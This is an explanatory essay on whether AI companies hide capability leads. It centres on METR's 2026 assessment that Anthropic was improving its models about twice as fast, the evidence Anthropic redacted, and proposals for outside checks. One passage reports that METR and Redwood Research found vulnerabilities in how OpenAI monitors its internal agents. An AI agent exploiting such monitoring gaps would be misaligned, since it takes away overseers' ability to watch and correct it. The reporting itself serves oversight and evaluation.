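Suppose that, given a company's silence, the probability of a large hidden advance is 26%, and that such an advance would have a 50% chance of showing up in a release during any six months. If the next six months bring no sign of it, the probability falls to about 15%, and after a year to about 8%. The 50% rate is a guess, and the company's original reason for silence may persist. But anyone who thinks the advance could stay hidden for years should explain why, since companies need revenue and employees talk.

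Company disclosures suggest that a lead of a few months is ordinary. Most estimates put the internal models of late 2026 less than nine months ahead of the companies' own products, and several put them about three months ahead. Believing that a company has a secret lead of a few months therefore requires little special evidence. Much more would be needed to show a two-year lead, and the disclosures of November and December provide no evidence of one.

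If the November internal model follows the same schedule as Mythos Preview, Anthropic will release a model of that class around the end of February 2027. If a released Claude model scored about 186 on AECI by then, that would confirm that the internal model's lead was real and lasted only a few months. For a fair comparison, Anthropic would need to score both models on the same version of the index, since new benchmarks can shift the scale.

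If Anthropic's releases instead stayed near 179 until the end of 2027, the internal model's lead would look much less important. The model might have been too expensive to sell or good mainly at benchmarks. Anthropic might also have judged it too dangerous, but the company would then have a reason to warn people, as it did in April. According to 机器之心, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. That may slow later models, but it doesn't explain a delay in releasing one that was already trained.

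The equivalent test for OpenAI is whether it releases a model with a base loss of 0.732 or lower on the same code. Such a release would confirm that the better predictor had become a product, but benchmarks and users' experience would still be needed to determine how much more it could do.

Someone who says in December 2026 that released models have stopped improving will be wrong as soon as one clearly beats Fable 5.2. Someone who says that the whole field has stopped already has to explain why Anthropic's internal model scored 6.9 points higher on AECI. They could argue that the scores are too uncertain or that a few more points have no practical value, but they couldn't say there is no sign of further progress.

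Confidence that a company has a large unpublished advance should fall if its next two major releases only continue its earlier trend, if rivals overtake it and it releases nothing to match them, or if evaluators with access to its internal models find nothing far more capable than its products.

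## An outside assessment of Anthropic with most of the evidence removed

AI companies choose which figures about their unreleased models to publish, so the figures can mislead outsiders even if they are all correct. An assessor who can look through a company's records is more likely to find what it left out. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded on November 5 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

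### What METR examined and what it concluded

METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself, according to an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied its data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

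Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main evidence METR could publish was a chart of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

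That interval covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

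None of these estimates supports a claim that Anthropic had stopped improving its models. A ratio of 1 would mean that progress had continued at its old pace, and even the lowest estimate is slightly above 1.

### One jump or a steeper trend

Soon after METR published its chart, dprkay had Claude redraw it without METR's trend lines and then with several different ones. Claude Mythos Preview stands well above the models before it, perhaps because it was larger. A reader could see a single jump in early 2026, a lasting increase in the pace, or both. When the fit included a jump at Mythos Preview, the later trend was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. When the acceleration was set to begin ten weeks after staff got the model, to give them time to use it, the figure was 1.69.

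To see why the choice matters, suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year and then gained 29 in one year, roughly as in METR's chart.

| Explanation | Gain in that year | Expected gain in the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| The pace rose to 29 points a year | 29 | 14.5 |
| One jump of 14 points, with the pace still at 15 | 29 | 7.5 |
| A jump of 4.5 points, with the pace at 24.5 | 29 | 12.3 |

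All three explanations fit the year's total but make different predictions. Six more months of scores could probably distinguish the first from the second. The predictions of the first and third would still be only about two points apart, too little to distinguish with scores this uncertain.

The unreleased models are the main evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a single jump a defensible explanation if one looks only at public models, but not once internal models are included. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that METR's data count against a jump alone, and guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. dprkay also allows that the bend in the trend may be noise, because the errors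 are very large.

Anthropic has since published one later score, for its best internal model from November, which scored 4.5 points above the September model. METR's estimate of 29 points a year would give a gain of 4.8 points over those two months, and the old pace of 15 would give 2.5. The result is closer to METR's estimate, but a two-point difference between single models is weak evidence.

### What Anthropic removed

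Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. This was an improvement on an earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

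In November METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could describe the AECI trend and give its overall conclusions. It could not describe other evidence it had seen, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

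Outsiders would need estimates of algorithmic progress to work out how much of Anthropic's improvement came from better methods. The redactions about bottlenecks also matter. Readers can see METR's conclusion that no shortage of computing power or data was holding Anthropic back, but the redactions hide the details behind it. That conclusion bears directly on whether the faster pace will last.

The removed evidence may be less decisive than a reader might guess from its removal. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Publishing all of it might therefore have added to the disagreement instead of resolving it.

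### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 is harder to check than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that training computation had not begun to grow faster. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

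Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra assumed two to three times as fast.

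Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery through labor alone takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final guess was that AI must now multiply researchers' labor about tenfold.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The two numbers agree surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because its earlier experiment with programmers had shown how badly people can misjudge such speedups.

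Cotra's calculation leaves out any extra computation for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. Using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli assumes that

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

A company would need 5.3 times as much labor to make progress 2.5 times as fast through labor alone. If it also had 2.5 times as much research computation, it would need only 2.5 times as much labor. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra computation reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

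METR's confidence about training computation does not resolve this objection, because computation for experiments can grow separately from computation for the final training run. The disagreement is also partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more computation because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was partly responsible for the purchase.

### Whether to believe METR

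A reader who accepts METR's conclusion has to trust that METR reported honestly, that it interpreted the evidence well, and that Anthropic showed it a fair selection. There is fairly strong reason to trust METR's honesty, because it has contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

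METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

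Critics still question METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts no cash from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. METR also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

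It is not obvious which way these ties would bias the result. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of faster progress. But its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Because METR's result suggested that the company had reached that threshold or soon would, a friendly assessor might have preferred a lower number.

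The redactions make METR's competence harder to judge. In September, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other researchers can tell which ones are careful. METR acknowledged that readers of the November assessment had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

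What METR did publish is encouraging because it includes analyses that weaken the headline figure and mentions disagreement within the team. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not just confirming what it already believed.

The selection of evidence is the hardest part to check. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computation between capabilities and safety. About 15 interviews is a small sample for a company with thousands of employees. METR ran no tests of its own on the unreleased models, so any error in Anthropic's benchmark scores would have carried over into the published trend.

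Someone who trusts METR's honesty but gives no weight to evidence they cannot see can still use the chart, which is compatible with anything from a slightly faster pace to one nearly three times as fast. METR's judgment is a reason to prefer a figure near the middle of that range, but a weaker reason to accept the 80% figure, which METR called substantially uncertain.

### The argument over secrecy

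Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is about safety as well as profit, since Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

Naam considers the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its rate of progress. He wants AI companies to compete to publish the most, and treats OpenAI's data on its research agents as the standard, with Google beginning to follow. The comparison is not entirely fair to Anthropic, because competitors can learn little about how to train a better model from a success rate on research tasks, but might learn a lot from a detailed account of bottlenecks. Still, Anthropic published its loss curve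 a month later, with figures for unreleased models, so it doesn't consider every internal training measure too sensitive to publish.

Brinsa is more concerned about timing. If models help build their successors, a delay in publishing could leave outsiders too little time to act on the information. Cotra adds that companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from published work, because legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share them privately. Secrecy about methods can therefore also slow the spread of safety work.

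Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get an assessment at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the full version. If they kept it confidential, they could check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

### Other ways to check unpublished progress

Evaluators placed inside companies get the most information, but the public still receives only what they can publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions.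 But it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Gyges objects that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR noted that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. OpenAI has also committed to accepting embedded evaluators. METR and Redwood Research had already spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

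Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter, as well as access. If embedded evaluators could run the same private test on each new internal model, they would have their own measure of progress and depend less on Anthropic's scores. They could publish the results without revealing how Anthropic trained the models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to publish loss curves, which can show improvements in pretraining before a product appears. But nobody outside the companies has confirmed the figures for unreleased models, and the curves don't include gains from reinforcement learning. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report internal models' scores on public benchmarks. This would cover those gains, but companies would still be scoring their own models unless outside evaluators repeated the tests.

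Delayed disclosure would address the worry about competitors more directly. If Anthropic agreed to release the redacted evidence after a year, for example, outsiders could check in November 2027 whether METR had interpreted it well, which would help them judge METR's next assessment. By then Anthropic's products would probably have surpassed the models METR studied, although competitors might still learn something from the methods. Companies already release some figures late, such as the internal scores going back to August that Anthropic published in December, but they choose the figures and the dates themselves.

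California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn of a dangerous internal model from these summaries before its release. The public would learn very little from them about the pace of progress, because the law exempts them from public-records requests and requires them to cover risk, not gains in capability.

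The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary, and Anthropic describes it as a pledge by companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Unless the auditors also examine capabilities, they could confirm that a company follows its own safety procedures without learning how fast its models are improving.
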